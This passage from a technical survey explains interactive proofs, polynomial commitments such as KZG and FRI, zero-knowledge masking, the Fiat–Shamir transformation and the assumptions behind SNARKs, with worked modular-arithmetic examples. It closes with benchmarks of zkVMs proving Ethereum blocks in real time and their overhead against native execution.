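GKR also fails without modification when the prover keeps part of the input secret. In the last step, the verifier must evaluate the extension of the input, which it can't do for a model whose weights are a trade secret. Even when the weights are public, it has to read all of them. If the prover sent its private data, the verifier could do the check, but the data would no longer be secret. For hard search problems, there is also evidence that no interactive proof can be much shorter than the solution itself.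 A commitment to the data solves both problems, but it makes the guarantee depend on cryptography. Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash function removes the interaction, but it also makes the guarantee depend on cryptography.

Two further cases need changes to the protocol itself. The first is computation with rounded numbers, which most scientific and AI software uses. The protocol's algebra relies on exact arithmetic, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) addresses this gap. The second is computation that consults an outside source of answers that has no circuit. For this case, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adds the requirement that the verifier consult the source far less often than the computation does.

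## Theory: from interactive proofs to SNARKs

The GKR protocol requires the verifier to interact with the prover and hold the entire input, and the protocol saves the verifier work only if the circuit is shallow. SNARKs remove these limits by adding cryptography to the same polynomial methods. Because they rely on cryptography, they are arguments rather than proofs in the strict sense.

### Committing to a polynomial

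At the end of GKR, the verifier needs the value of the input's multilinear extension at a random point. A polynomial commitment lets the prover supply that value without handing over the input. The prover commits to the polynomial before it knows the point, then sends the value at that point with a short proof that it matches the commitment. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains that GKR-based systems use this method to prove neural-network outputs while the model's weights stay with the prover.

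The best-known scheme is KZG, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg published in 2010. *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) defines it formally. KZG uses elliptic curves, on which anyone can turn a number a into a point g^a, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover a from g^a. Multiplying g^a by g^b gives g^(a+b), so anyone can add hidden numbers. On some curves, an operation called a pairing also lets anyone check a product of two hidden numbers.

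As a small example, suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the prover's polynomial is φ(X) = X² + 3X + 2.

1. Setup: someone picks a secret number τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, and deletes τ. Let τ be 10.
2. Commit: the prover combines the published points into C = g^φ(τ). Since φ(10) = 132, which is 31 modulo 101, C is g^31, but the prover never learns the number 31.
3. Ask: the verifier asks for the value of φ at 4.
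4. Open: the prover answers 30. The polynomial φ(X) − 30 is zero at X = 4, so it is divisible by X − 4, and the quotient is X + 7. The prover sends g^(τ+7), which is g^17.
5. Check: the verifier uses the pairing to confirm that φ(τ) − 30 equals (τ − 4)(τ + 7). The hidden numbers are 31 − 30 = 1 and 6 × 17 = 102, which is also 1.

If the prover gives a false value, the division leaves a remainder, so there is no quotient polynomial from which to compute the last point. But someone who had kept τ could compute a point that passes the check without one. To pass off 40 as the value at 4, they would divide 31 − 40 by 10 − 4 modulo 101, get 49, and send g^49. The check would succeed because 6 × 49 = 294, which is −9 modulo 101.

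Everyone who relies on such proofs must therefore trust that nobody kept τ. Real projects usually have many people generate it jointly, so that it stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes their share. In *A Comparative Analysis of zk-SNARKs and zk-STARKs*, Nainwal, Kamble and Awathare (2025) tested a simple curve-based program that keeps its setup secrets in the code. They note that this is acceptable for an experiment but would allow forgeries in production.

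KZG's advantage is that its commitment and opening proof are each a single curve point, however large the polynomial. According to *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025), comparable schemes without pairings also have constant-size commitments, but their opening proofs grow with the logarithm of the polynomial's length.

### Commitments from hash functions

The other main family needs only a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A Merkle tree commits to a table by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. To open one entry of a million-entry table, the prover sends the entry and 20 neighboring hashes (about 640 bytes), and the verifier recomputes the path to the root.

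The prover encodes the data before committing, so that a few random openings can expose a single false entry. In an example that Nainwal and colleagues tested, the prover runs about a thousand steps of a recurrence in which each number is the sum of the squares of the previous two. It finds the polynomial of degree below 1,024 that passes through the recorded values, evaluates it at 8,192 points, and commits to the resulting table. Two different polynomials of degree below 1,024 agree at no more than 1,023 points, so changing one recorded value changes more than seven eighths of the table.

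A dishonest prover could also commit to a table that doesn't come from any low-degree polynomial. The FRI protocol tests for this by repeatedly folding the polynomial in half. For example, separating the even and odd powers of f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ gives (1 + 3Y) + X(2 + 4Y), where Y = X². The verifier sends a random challenge, say 5, and the prover commits to a table for (1 + 3Y) + 5(2 + 4Y) = 11 + 23Y, which has half as many coefficients as f. They repeat this until only a constant is left.

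To check a fold, the verifier opens the old table at two opposite points, such as 2 and −2. The values there, 49 and −23, give an even part of (49 − 23)/2 = 13 and an odd part of (49 + 23)/4 = 18. The new table must therefore contain 13 + 5 × 18 = 103 at Y = 4, and it does, since 11 + 23 × 4 = 103.

If the original table is far from every low-degree polynomial, a large share of these checks will fail unless the challenges are very unlucky. If half of the possible checks would fail, 128 random checks reduce the chance of acceptance to 2^−128. The number of checks a system needs depends on bounds from coding theory, and some systems relied on conjectured bounds that researchers later disproved.

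The prover can also use FRI to open a value. To show that f(z) = v, it forms the quotient (f(X) − v)/(X − z), as in KZG, and uses FRI to show that the quotient has low degree.

Hash-based proofs are much larger than curve-based ones because the verifier needs dozens of openings in every folded table. ZKProof's *Information Theoretic Proof Systems Part II* (2020) puts typical sizes at 100 to 200 kilobytes, compared with 1 to 2 kilobytes for curve-based proofs. But hash-based systems need no secret setup. A large quantum computer could also recover τ from the published points of KZG and forge any proof, while no comparable attack on good hash functions is known. Some curve-based commitments also need no secret setup. Hyrax combines GKR with one of these, but its proofs grow with the square root of the secret input's size, and a quantum computer would break it too.

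It is less clear which family means less work for the prover. Nainwal and colleagues expect hash-based provers to do more work, particularly on small computations, because of repeated polynomial evaluations and low-degree tests. But ZKProof points out that avoiding curve operations can make provers faster. Hash-based systems can also use smaller numbers. In the programs that Nainwal and colleagues tested, the curve-based proof needs arithmetic modulo a 254-bit prime, while the hash-based one uses a 32-bit prime, which fits into a processor's built-in arithmetic. But *FASTAR* (2026), which proposes special hardware for FRI, identifies large data volumes and irregular memory access as a major difficulty, along with the number of hashes and field operations.

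### Checking every step at once

Commitments also remove the restriction to shallow circuits. GKR works back through the circuit layer by layer because the verifier has no access to the intermediate values. If the prover commits to the whole trace, the verifier can check all the steps at once.

The recurrence is a good example, since it is the kind of long, narrow computation for which GKR saves no work. Let f be the polynomial through the recorded values, and place the steps at points such that multiplying by a fixed number w leads from each point to the next. The rule of the recurrence then becomes

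f(w²x) − f(wx)² − f(x)² = 0

at the point x of every step. A polynomial is zero at all these points only if it is divisible by Z, the polynomial with exactly these roots. The prover therefore commits to the quotient Q, and the verifier checks at one random point that the left-hand side equals Q times Z. If any step is false, no suitable Q exists, and the two sides differ at almost every point. The number of messages for this check doesn't depend on the number of steps.

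Circuits with irregular wiring need an extra argument that each gate received the right values. If the wiring has no short description, someone has to read the whole circuit once and commit to its wiring polynomials. This commitment can be reused for every later proof, unlike the values that a GKR verifier prepares in advance.

In exchange, the prover must commit to every intermediate value, whereas with GKR it commits only to the input. For a circuit with a million inputs and 100 layers of a million gates each, the prover commits to roughly 100 times as many values as it would with GKR. GKR therefore remains attractive for neural networks, which have huge layers but not very many of them.

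### Hiding the prover's data

Keeping the input away from the verifier doesn't make a proof zero-knowledge. The prover computes every sum-check message from its data, so the messages can reveal parts of that data. A plain commitment also leaks information, because anyone with a good guess at the data can commit to the guess and check whether the two commitments match.

The usual remedy is to mask every message with a random polynomial. To hide a sum-check on g with total H, the prover first commits to a random polynomial ρ and sends its total R. The verifier then picks a random number c, and the two run the protocol on g + cρ, whose total should be H + cR. The masking doesn't help a prover cheat, because errors in H and R cancel for at most one value of c.

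The openings at the end also reveal a few values. In Sanjaya and colleagues' system, the model's architecture is public, so the prover knows in advance how many openings there will be and adds enough random terms to mask them all.

Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if a program called a simulator, which doesn't know the secret, can produce records that nobody can feasibly tell apart from those of real conversations between the prover and verifier. Since the verifier could have generated such a record without the prover, it learns nothing from the conversation except that the statement is true. The simulator doesn't break soundness because it can choose the challenges before the messages, which a prover can't do.

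Implementations don't always meet the conditions of these theorems. In a hash-based system, the prover hashes each table entry together with a random string, the salt, so that nobody can find the entry by hashing guesses. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites theorems that guarantee secrecy even against quantum computers if the salts hide the entries perfectly or almost perfectly and the hash functions behave like random ones. Its implementation generates the salts with a pseudorandom generator and uses one hash function for the table entries, the tree and the challenges. The theorems therefore don't apply directly, and the paper concludes that the system needs a separate security argument.

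### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In all these protocols, the verifier sends only random challenges. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir described how to remove such a verifier from identification schemes, and the same method works here. The prover computes each challenge itself, as a hash of the statement and all messages so far, and publishes the complete record. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the record. The prover has to fix each message before the hash determines the next challenge, so it can't simply choose a convenient challenge.

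A cheating prover can, however, test many messages against the hash function in private and publish only one that succeeds, whereas in a live session it gets one attempt at each challenge. In the sum-check example modulo 101, suppose the prover claims a total of 4 when the correct total is 3. It can open with any of 100 different linear polynomials, each of which lets it escape detection at exactly one of the 101 possible challenges. Trying them all gives it a 63 percent chance of success in the first round alone, compared with 1 percent in a live session.

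Non-interactive proofs therefore need a much smaller soundness error. In the GKR example with 105 million gates, a single challenge modulo 2^61 − 1 gives a cheater at most about a 1 in 10^17 chance of success. That is negligible in a live session, but a thousand graphics cards, each computing a billion hashes per second, could make 10^17 attempts in just over a day. Designers usually draw the challenges from a field with more than 2^100 elements.

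The standard security argument uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a huge table of random values that anyone can look up but nobody can analyze. In this model, every attempt gets a fresh random challenge, so a cheater can do no better than keep trying. Real hash functions, however, are short programs. *The random oracle methodology, revisited* presents signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the model but insecure with any real hash function. Kalai, one of the inventors of GKR, therefore describes the model as insecure in general in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (2018).

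The early counterexamples don't show that a particular SNARK is weak, because researchers designed them to fail. But they mean that a proof in the random oracle model is strong evidence of security, not a guarantee. Attackers have since broken some uses of the transformation.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation can also be proved sound for sum-check and GKR without random oracles. In *SNARGs for Bounded Depth Computations and PPAD Hardness from Sub-Exponential LWE*, Jawale, Kalai and colleagues construct hash functions that make the transformation sound if learning with errors (LWE) is hard enough. LWE is the well-studied problem of recovering secret numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error. The length of the resulting proofs still grows with the depth of the circuit.

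### From checkable proofs to SNARKs

The first one-message proofs for general computations came from research on verifiers that question more than one prover. In the late 1980s, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson studied a verifier that questions two provers who can't communicate. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that such a verifier can check any computation of T steps with very short questions and answers. Because the questions are so short, there are few enough of them that a prover can write all the answers in one long string. The verifier then reads the string in only a few places.

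This string is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The PCP theorem of 1992 shows that any proof of length T can be rewritten, at length polynomial in T, so that a verifier who reads just three bits detects a false statement with constant probability. Repeating the check makes the error as small as needed. But as Kalai notes, the string is at least as long as the computation, so it is too long for the verifier to receive or store.

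Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a Merkle tree. The verifier chooses a hash function, the prover sends the root of a tree over the PCP, the verifier names a few positions, and the prover opens them. This four-message protocol works for any NP statement, and its security relies only on nobody being able to find collisions in the hash function. Two years later, Silvio Micali removed the interaction by deriving the positions from a hash of the root, a technique he took from Fiat and Shamir. The result was the first succinct one-message argument, proved secure in the random oracle model.

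The scheme was still far too slow, because the best PCPs are complicated and take a lot of computation to write down. ZKProof traces practical SNARKs to two ways of relaxing the requirements. One is to let the prover send several strings, with a random challenge after each. This is an interactive oracle proof, and FRI is an example. The hash-based systems STARK, Aurora and Fractal work this way.

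The other is to let the verifier ask for weighted sums of the string's entries instead of single entries. Suppose the string contains the value of every gate in a circuit and the product of every pair of those values. The verifier picks random weights and asks for the weighted sum of the gate values, then for the matching combination of products, which must equal the square of that sum. Its third query combines all the gate equations with random weights. These three answers are enough to check the whole circuit, with an error of about 2/|F|.

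But a circuit with a million gates has about a trillion such products. In 2013, Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova found a version whose string is only about as long as the circuit. In these systems, a trusted setup publishes the questions in a hidden form. The prover can compute the answers without learning the questions, and anyone can check the answers with pairings. Proofs in Jens Groth's later version are three curve points, or about 1,000 bits, but every new circuit needs its own setup.

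*SoK* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 40 SNARKs, describes the approach that now dominates. A compiler turns the program into a circuit and then into polynomial equations. An interactive protocol reduces these equations to claims about the values of a few polynomials at random points, and a polynomial commitment lets the verifier check those claims. The Fiat–Shamir transformation then removes the interaction. Designers can replace the commitment scheme without changing the rest, so the same protocol can produce either small proofs based on elliptic curves or quantum-resistant proofs based on hashes.

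### Lookup arguments

Some simple operations are awkward to write as polynomial equations. One is max(0, x), a function often used in neural networks, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A finite field has no natural order, so "negative" has no direct meaning there. A polynomial that matches the function on 256 inputs can also have a degree as high as 255. A circuit could split x into bits and read the sign from them, but that adds many gates for every value.

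A lookup argument uses a public table instead. The prover shows that every pair of input and output in its computation appears somewhere in the table. A very small table for max(0, x) could look like this:

| Input x | Output y | x + 10y | Times used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 1 |

Suppose the computation applies the function to −1, 2, −1 and 1. The prover commits to the four pairs and to the last column, which counts how often each row occurs. The verifier then picks a random number, here 10, to merge each pair into a single number x + 10y. The four pairs become −1, 22, −1 and 11. If they all come from the table, then

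(X + 1)(X − 22)(X + 1)(X − 11) = (X + 1)²(X − 11)(X − 22),

where the left side comes from the computation and the right side from the table and the counts. The verifier checks this at one random value of X. If the prover had claimed that max(0, −1) is 1, the left side would contain the factor X − 9. No choice of counts produces that factor on the right, so the two sides would differ at almost every X.

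The method works for any function, however irregular, whose table is small enough to handle. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, and one computation can use it millions of times. A table for a function of two 16-bit numbers would need more than four billion rows, so designers split such functions into smaller pieces.

### Proofs about other proofs

A SNARK verifier is a short program, so a prover can prove that the verifier accepted an earlier proof. This technique, called recursion, lets the user check only the last proof of a long computation. A prover can split the computation into a thousand pieces, prove them on different machines, and then combine the proofs in pairs until one is left. It can also extend a running computation step by step, with each new proof covering the latest step and the proof before it.

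Recursion can also make proofs smaller. A prover can first produce a large proof with a hash-based system, then use a curve-based system to prove that the large proof passes verification. The final proof is small, but its soundness depends on both systems, so it loses the hash-based system's resistance to quantum computers.

The word "knowledge" in "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge" means that an efficient procedure could extract the data that the prover claims to have from any prover that succeeds. An outer proof about an inner proof needs this guarantee because an argument system may have convincing proofs of false statements, so showing only that an acceptable inner proof exists would be worthless. With an argument of knowledge, the outer prover must have actually found an inner proof, which it can't feasibly do for a false statement. Claims about secret model weights need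 the same guarantee, since weights that fit the commitment may exist even if the prover doesn't have them.

The random oracle model doesn't fully cover recursion. The outer circuit has to compute the inner verifier's hash function, but the model replaces that function with a random table, which has no small circuit. Designers of recursive systems use a real hash function instead and assume that security carries over.

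### Which assumptions the guarantees need

Theorists can justify one-message arguments for deterministic computations under much weaker assumptions than for NP statements. If the program and its input are public, the statement concerns a deterministic computation that the verifier could repeat, given enough time. If a model's weights are secret, the prover claims to know weights that match a commitment and produce the output. This is an NP statement, with the weights as the certificate.

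In 2014, *How to Delegate Computations* by Kalai, Raz and Rothblum gave a scheme with one message in each direction for every polynomial-time computation. It starts from a protocol with several isolated provers. The verifier encrypts each prover's question under a different key and sends all the questions to a single prover, which computes the answers without decrypting them. Earlier researchers had found that this approach can fail. The encryption keeps each answer from revealing anything about the other questions, but a cheating prover can still coordinate its answers in ways that isolated provers can't. Physicists call this a no-signaling strategy. Kalai and colleagues built a protocol that remains sound against it, assuming a strong form of private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one.

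Only the holder of the keys can check these answers. *SNARGs for P from LWE* (Choudhuri, Jain and Jin, 2021) constructs one-message proofs for all polynomial-time deterministic computations, assuming only that LWE is hard for polynomial-time attackers. These proofs are SNARGs, which are SNARKs without the knowledge property. For a computation of T steps, the proof size and verification time grow only as a power of log T. *SNARGs for P from Sub-exponential DDH and QR* (Hulett, Jawale and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result with somewhat longer proofs. It uses older number-theoretic assumptions, so such proofs don't depend on LWE alone.

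*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) proves that no black-box reduction can establish the security of a SNARG for NP from any falsifiable assumption. An assumption is falsifiable if it amounts to a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether an attacker has won. Nearly all common assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable, including the hardness of factoring. A black-box reduction, the standard kind of security proof, is a procedure that would win the game by using any successful cheating prover, without looking at how that prover works.

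The argument relies on the proofs being much shorter than the certificates. For a suitable hard problem, a cheater with unlimited computing power could produce false statements with acceptable proofs that no efficient procedure can tell apart from true statements with honest proofs. A reduction must win its game with this cheater's help, so it would win just as well with the help of an efficient program that supplies true statements and honest proofs. The reduction and this program would together break the assumption without the cheater, so the assumption would be false.

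The theorem rules out one way of proving SNARKs secure, but it doesn't show that they are insecure. It concerns cheaters who choose the false statement after seeing the public parameters. Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, prove related barriers for cheaters who must choose the statement beforehand, when the public parameters are shorter than the certificate. One of their results covers arguments that a prover can keep updating as a computation goes on, as in recursion.

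*SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems* (Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists the known ways to get SNARGs for all of NP. One is to use random oracles or knowledge assumptions, which state that anyone who can compute certain values must also know the secret numbers behind them. The other is to use very powerful tools such as program obfuscation, which hides how a program works while keeping it usable. The paper adds a third way, which combines standard assumptions with a new one. The new assumption is roughly that a weak system of arithmetic can't prove the correctness of any efficient way to certify that certain logical truths have no short proofs. If it is false, a logic problem that has been open for decades has a surprisingly simple answer.

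The SNARKs used in practice rely on random oracles, knowledge assumptions or similar idealized models, even for deterministic programs, because these allow much faster provers. In the table, the curve-based column covers systems that use pairings, and the SNARK proof sizes are typical values from 2020.

| | GKR | Curve-based SNARKs | Hash-based SNARKs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soundness holds against | any prover | provers with bounded computing power | provers with bounded computing power |
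| Main assumptions | none | hard problems on elliptic curves, plus knowledge assumptions or idealized models | a collision-resistant hash function that behaves like a random oracle |
| Trusted setup | no | usually | no |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | none on soundness | breaks soundness | no known break |
| Conversation | many rounds | one message | one message |
| Input the verifier never sees | no | yes | yes |
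| Zero-knowledge | no | optional | optional |
| Long sequential programs | no saving for the verifier | yes | yes |
| Proof size | grows with depth, 110 kB in the 100-layer example | 1–2 kB, or about 1,000 bits for Groth's scheme | 100–200 kB |

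## Benchmarks: proving ordinary programs

SNARKs prove statements about circuits or polynomial equations, but most people write programs in languages such as C or Rust. Experts can translate a program into equations by hand, but they have to start again for each one. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, needs only one set of equations, which describes a simple processor. It can prove that any program compiled for that processor ran correctly. Most zkVMs use RISC-V, an open instruction set that ordinary compilers support. Despite the name, many zkVMs don't hide the prover's data.

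### How a zkVM proves a compiled program

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes the first steps of proving a program with a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). The zkVM runs the program one instruction at a time and records the registers, memory contents and control signals in an execution trace, a table with one row per instruction. Polynomial equations then link the values in each row. For an "add" instruction, the equations must ensure that the destination register holds the sum of the two source registers modulo 2^32.

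This rule takes several equations. Many zkVMs compute modulo a 31-bit prime, which is too small to represent every value of a 32-bit register, so they split each register into parts. With two 16-bit halves, upper half first, 70,000 becomes (1, 4,464) and 65,000 becomes (0, 65,000). The lower halves add up to 69,464, which is 65,536 + 3,928, so the lower half of the result is 3,928 and 1 carries to the upper half. The upper halves and the carry add up to 2, so the result is (2, 3,928), or 135,000. The equations must check both sums and that each carry is 0 or 1. A lookup argument checks that every half lies between 0 and 65,535.

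Reading from memory is harder to check, because the program may have written the value millions of rows earlier. In one common method, the prover lists all memory accesses twice, once in order of time and once sorted by address and then by time. Suppose a program writes 7 to address 20, writes 5 to address 12, and then reads address 20. In the sorted list, the read comes directly after the write of 7, so an equation on neighboring rows can check that the read returns 7. The prover shows that the two lists have the same entries by comparing two products, as in a lookup argument.

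A long trace doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory, so the zkVM cuts it into segments and proves each one separately, often on many cards at once. Each proof includes the processor's registers and a commitment to its memory at the start and end of the segment. The zkVM then uses recursion to combine the proofs into one and check that each segment starts in the state where the previous one ended.

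### Where the overhead comes from

Running the program and recording the trace usually takes much less work than generating the proof. A processor adds two numbers in less than a nanosecond, but the prover has to fill a row of field elements for that addition, encode the columns redundantly and hash the result into Merkle trees. According to *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), the work of proving rises with the number of processor cycles, and an exact estimate must also include the auxiliary tables and the checks between them.

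Recursion can take as long as all the proving steps before it. ZKsync, a company that builds on the Ethereum blockchain, reported that the first version of its zkVM, Airbender, proved an Ethereum block in 17 seconds on one graphics card without recursion and in under 35 seconds with it.

The emulated processor also lacks features that make real processors fast, such as caches, speculative execution and special instructions for cryptography (Hagopian, *Benchmarking zkVMs for Ethereum*, 2025). Compilers optimize for processors that have these features, so their optimizations don't always speed up proving. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) measured the effect on two zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1. On RISC Zero, optimization made proving more than 2 percent faster in 302 cases and more than 2 percent slower in 241. On SP1, the counts were 347 and 174.

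### The early record

The idea of proving that a processor ran a program correctly goes back to TinyRAM, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2013. In the same year, Bryan Parno and colleagues published Pinocchio, which compiled part of the C language directly into equations. Programmers using Pinocchio had to fix the number of loop iterations in advance, and their programs couldn't use memory freely.

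Walfish and Blumberg compared these systems and several others on the same server. One of their two test programs multiplied 128-by-128 matrices, which took 3.5 milliseconds in ordinary C. Except for the sum-check provers on favorable computations, proving took several orders of magnitude longer than running the program. The overhead at the time was typically a factor of a thousand to a million. TinyRAM's overhead was far higher because its circuits were orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's for the same program. It could run only very short programs, so Walfish and Blumberg had to extrapolate its results.

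The verifier didn't necessarily gain anything either, because checking a Pinocchio proof took about 10 milliseconds, longer than the multiplication itself. Outsourcing looked better against a second baseline, an exact-arithmetic library that took 103 milliseconds, but the verifier still had to check thousands of multiplications before the time saved made up for the setup. TinyRAM's setup would have taken about nine months of processor time, which would have required 265 million multiplications to recover. Switching between the two baselines also changes every overhead figure by a factor of 29.

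TinyRAM's most useful contribution was probably its memory check, which rearranged memory accesses much as zkVMs do now. A system called Pantry instead hashed data at every access, so each access took tens of thousands of times as much computation as basic arithmetic. Pantry's successor, Buffet, adopted TinyRAM's method and greatly reduced this computation.

### Proving Ethereum blocks

Most of the money and effort behind zkVMs now comes from blockchains. Ethereum is a public ledger scheduled to add a new block of transactions every 12 seconds. Thousands of computers re-execute each block to check it. Hagopian explains that one machine could instead generate a proof that the block was executed correctly, which the others could check in a few milliseconds. The prover receives the block and the account data needed to execute it, and the program checks that data against a hash of the ledger's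 previous state.

In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set its criteria for real-time proving. A system must prove at least 99 percent of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts. Proofs must be smaller than 300 KiB and require no trusted setup. The foundation wants 128 bits of security, meaning forging a proof should take about 2^128 steps, but accepts 100 bits for the first months.

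Two months earlier, the best systems had needed far more hardware. The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving* describes a test in which 200 graphics cards proved 93 percent of 10,000 blocks within the 12-second limit. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a later version, running on 16 newer cards, proved 99.7 percent of blocks within 12 seconds and 95.4 percent within 10 seconds. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reports that by December 2025 proving times had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and costs had fallen 45-fold.

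Axiom has published a series of results for its zkVM, OpenVM. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026) gave the first figures in January. In April, *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) put the average cost at one cent per block. In July, *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported that a preview version met the 10-second target on a single workstation, although Axiom doesn't recommend this version for production. *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ZKsync's Airbender Prime met the same target with one card in an October test.

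The energy figures below are estimates based on the cards' rated power (450 watts for the RTX 4090, 575 for the RTX 5090 and up to 600 for the RTX PRO 6000) multiplied by the average proving time, or by 10 seconds for Airbender Prime. They exclude the rest of the machine.

| Date | zkVM | Graphics cards | Average time per block | 99% of blocks within | Energy per block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
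| May 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 200 RTX 4090 | 10.3 s | over 12 s | 258 Wh |
| January 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 | 16 RTX 5090 | – | 11.8 s | – |
| April 2026 | OpenVM 2.0 Beta | 16 RTX 5090 | 4.4 s | 7.9 s | 11 Wh |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 RTX 5090 | 2.4 s | 3.7 s | 6 Wh |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 5.0 s | 9.7 s | 3 Wh |
| October 2026 | Airbender Prime | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | – | 10 s | under 2 Wh |

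Energy per block fell about 80-fold between the May 2025 test and OpenVM's four-card result. With OpenVM 2.1, using four times as many cards only about doubles proving speed, so the larger cluster uses about twice the energy per block. A likely reason is that the last stages of recursion leave little work to do in parallel.

These systems differ in security. OpenVM claims 100 bits based on proved bounds, while some other systems rely on mathematical conjectures for their stated level. Kadianakis set the end of 2026 as the deadline for 128 proved bits. L2BEAT, a site that monitors blockchain systems, notes that Airbender's first release aimed for 81 bits, and EconoTimes gives no level for Airbender Prime. Lower security usually reduces the computation needed for proving, so the one-card result may not be directly comparable with OpenVM's.

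Ethereum doesn't yet rely on such proofs. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial that an Ethereum Foundation engineer ran on an Ethereum test network. The trial used OpenVM with two block-checking programs, each on eight RTX 5090 cards, and had produced more than 36,000 proofs by late October. The engineer advised operators to keep re-executing blocks.

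### Results on common test programs

*Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 systems, including seven zkVMs, on an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. One task was to prove the SHA-256 hash of a 2,048-byte message. Binius, which requires a hand-written circuit and works directly on bits, took 103 milliseconds. Among the zkVMs, Ligetron took about 50 times as long, and Miden took 35.6 seconds.

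An M1 computes this hash in about a microsecond, so proving it takes roughly 100,000 times as long with Binius and more than 30 million times as long with Miden. A single short message is a harsh test because every proof requires some fixed work, however small the computation. Many of the systems also needed between 2 and 10 gigabytes of memory, more than a phone app can usually use.

On another task, verifying a digital signature, Miden was the fastest at 346 milliseconds. Without a proof, checking a signature takes much longer than hashing 2,048 bytes. Miden proves the signature check faster than the hash because its instruction set includes an accelerator for elliptic curves, a separate set of equations designed for that one operation.

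The ranking changes again for simple loops. Starknet (2025) timed six provers on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, using a 24-core server without graphics cards. The zkVM Jolt was almost five times as fast as SP1 for 32,768 steps, but less than three times as fast for 131,072 steps. SP1 took only about 1.7 times as long for four times as many steps, which again suggests a large fixed overhead. The times for SP1, RISC Zero and OpenVM also include combining all proofs into one. The versions date from July 2025, and the company behind Starknet makes two of the six provers, so these results are weak evidence of the current ranking.

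### Overhead against native execution

Vendors often state a zkVM's speed in megahertz, the number of million processor cycles it can prove per second. In January 2026, OpenVM 2.0 proved CoreMark, a standard test program for small processors, at 139 MHz on 16 RTX 5090 cards. One cycle corresponds to roughly one instruction. Suppose a modern desktop core runs at 5 GHz and completes three instructions per cycle, or 15 billion per second. The overhead for one second of native work is then:

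- **In waiting time:** 15 billion / 139 million ≈ 108, so the proof takes 108 seconds.
- **In machine time:** 108 × 16 ≈ 1,730 seconds of graphics-card time for one second on one core.
- **In energy:** 16 × 575 watts × 108 seconds ≈ 1 million joules. A core that draws 20 watts uses 20 joules, so the overhead is about 50,000.

The assumptions about the core could easily be off by a factor of two. OpenVM has also become faster since January, when it proved 99 percent of Ethereum blocks within 11.8 seconds. By July, it did so within 3.7 seconds on the same number of cards. If proving CoreMark sped up as much, the energy overhead would now be a factor of about 16,000. That would be within the range of the circuit-based systems of 2015, but OpenVM proves ordinary compiled programs, for which TinyRAM needed orders of magnitude more work than those systems.

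Specialized provers have much lower overhead. Ron Rothblum reports that proving large batches of standard hashes with Flock, a SNARK designed for this task, takes less than 250 times as long as computing the hashes on a single core of an Apple M4 Max. Flock proves only fixed circuits of bit operations, so it can't replace a zkVM, though a zkVM could use a similar prover as an accelerator.

### How far the results carry over

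Ethereum blocks are an unusual workload, so their proving results could be better or worse than those for another program of similar length. Checking a block involves a lot of hashing and other standard cryptography, which Hagopian counts among the hardest operations for zkVMs. Developers have built accelerators for these operations, but a compiler or a route planner would benefit much less from them. However, the zkVM also has to emulate the virtual machine that Ethereum's transactions run on, which adds work. *vApps* (2025) measured up to 832 times as many cycles for programs run this way as for the same programs in native Rust.

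Averages over real blocks also hide the worst cases. Users pay for Ethereum transactions in gas, a unit meant to reflect the resources needed to run them, not to prove them, so an attacker could fill a block with operations that are easy to run but slow to prove. The Ethereum Foundation calculates that a prover must handle 7.5 million gas per second, whatever the operations, to prove a full block of 60 million gas in 8 seconds. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* found that one common hash was about 12 times slower to prove in RISC Zero than in SP1, while another was about 10 times faster, probably because the two zkVMs have different accelerators. The worst block for one zkVM may therefore cause no problems for another.

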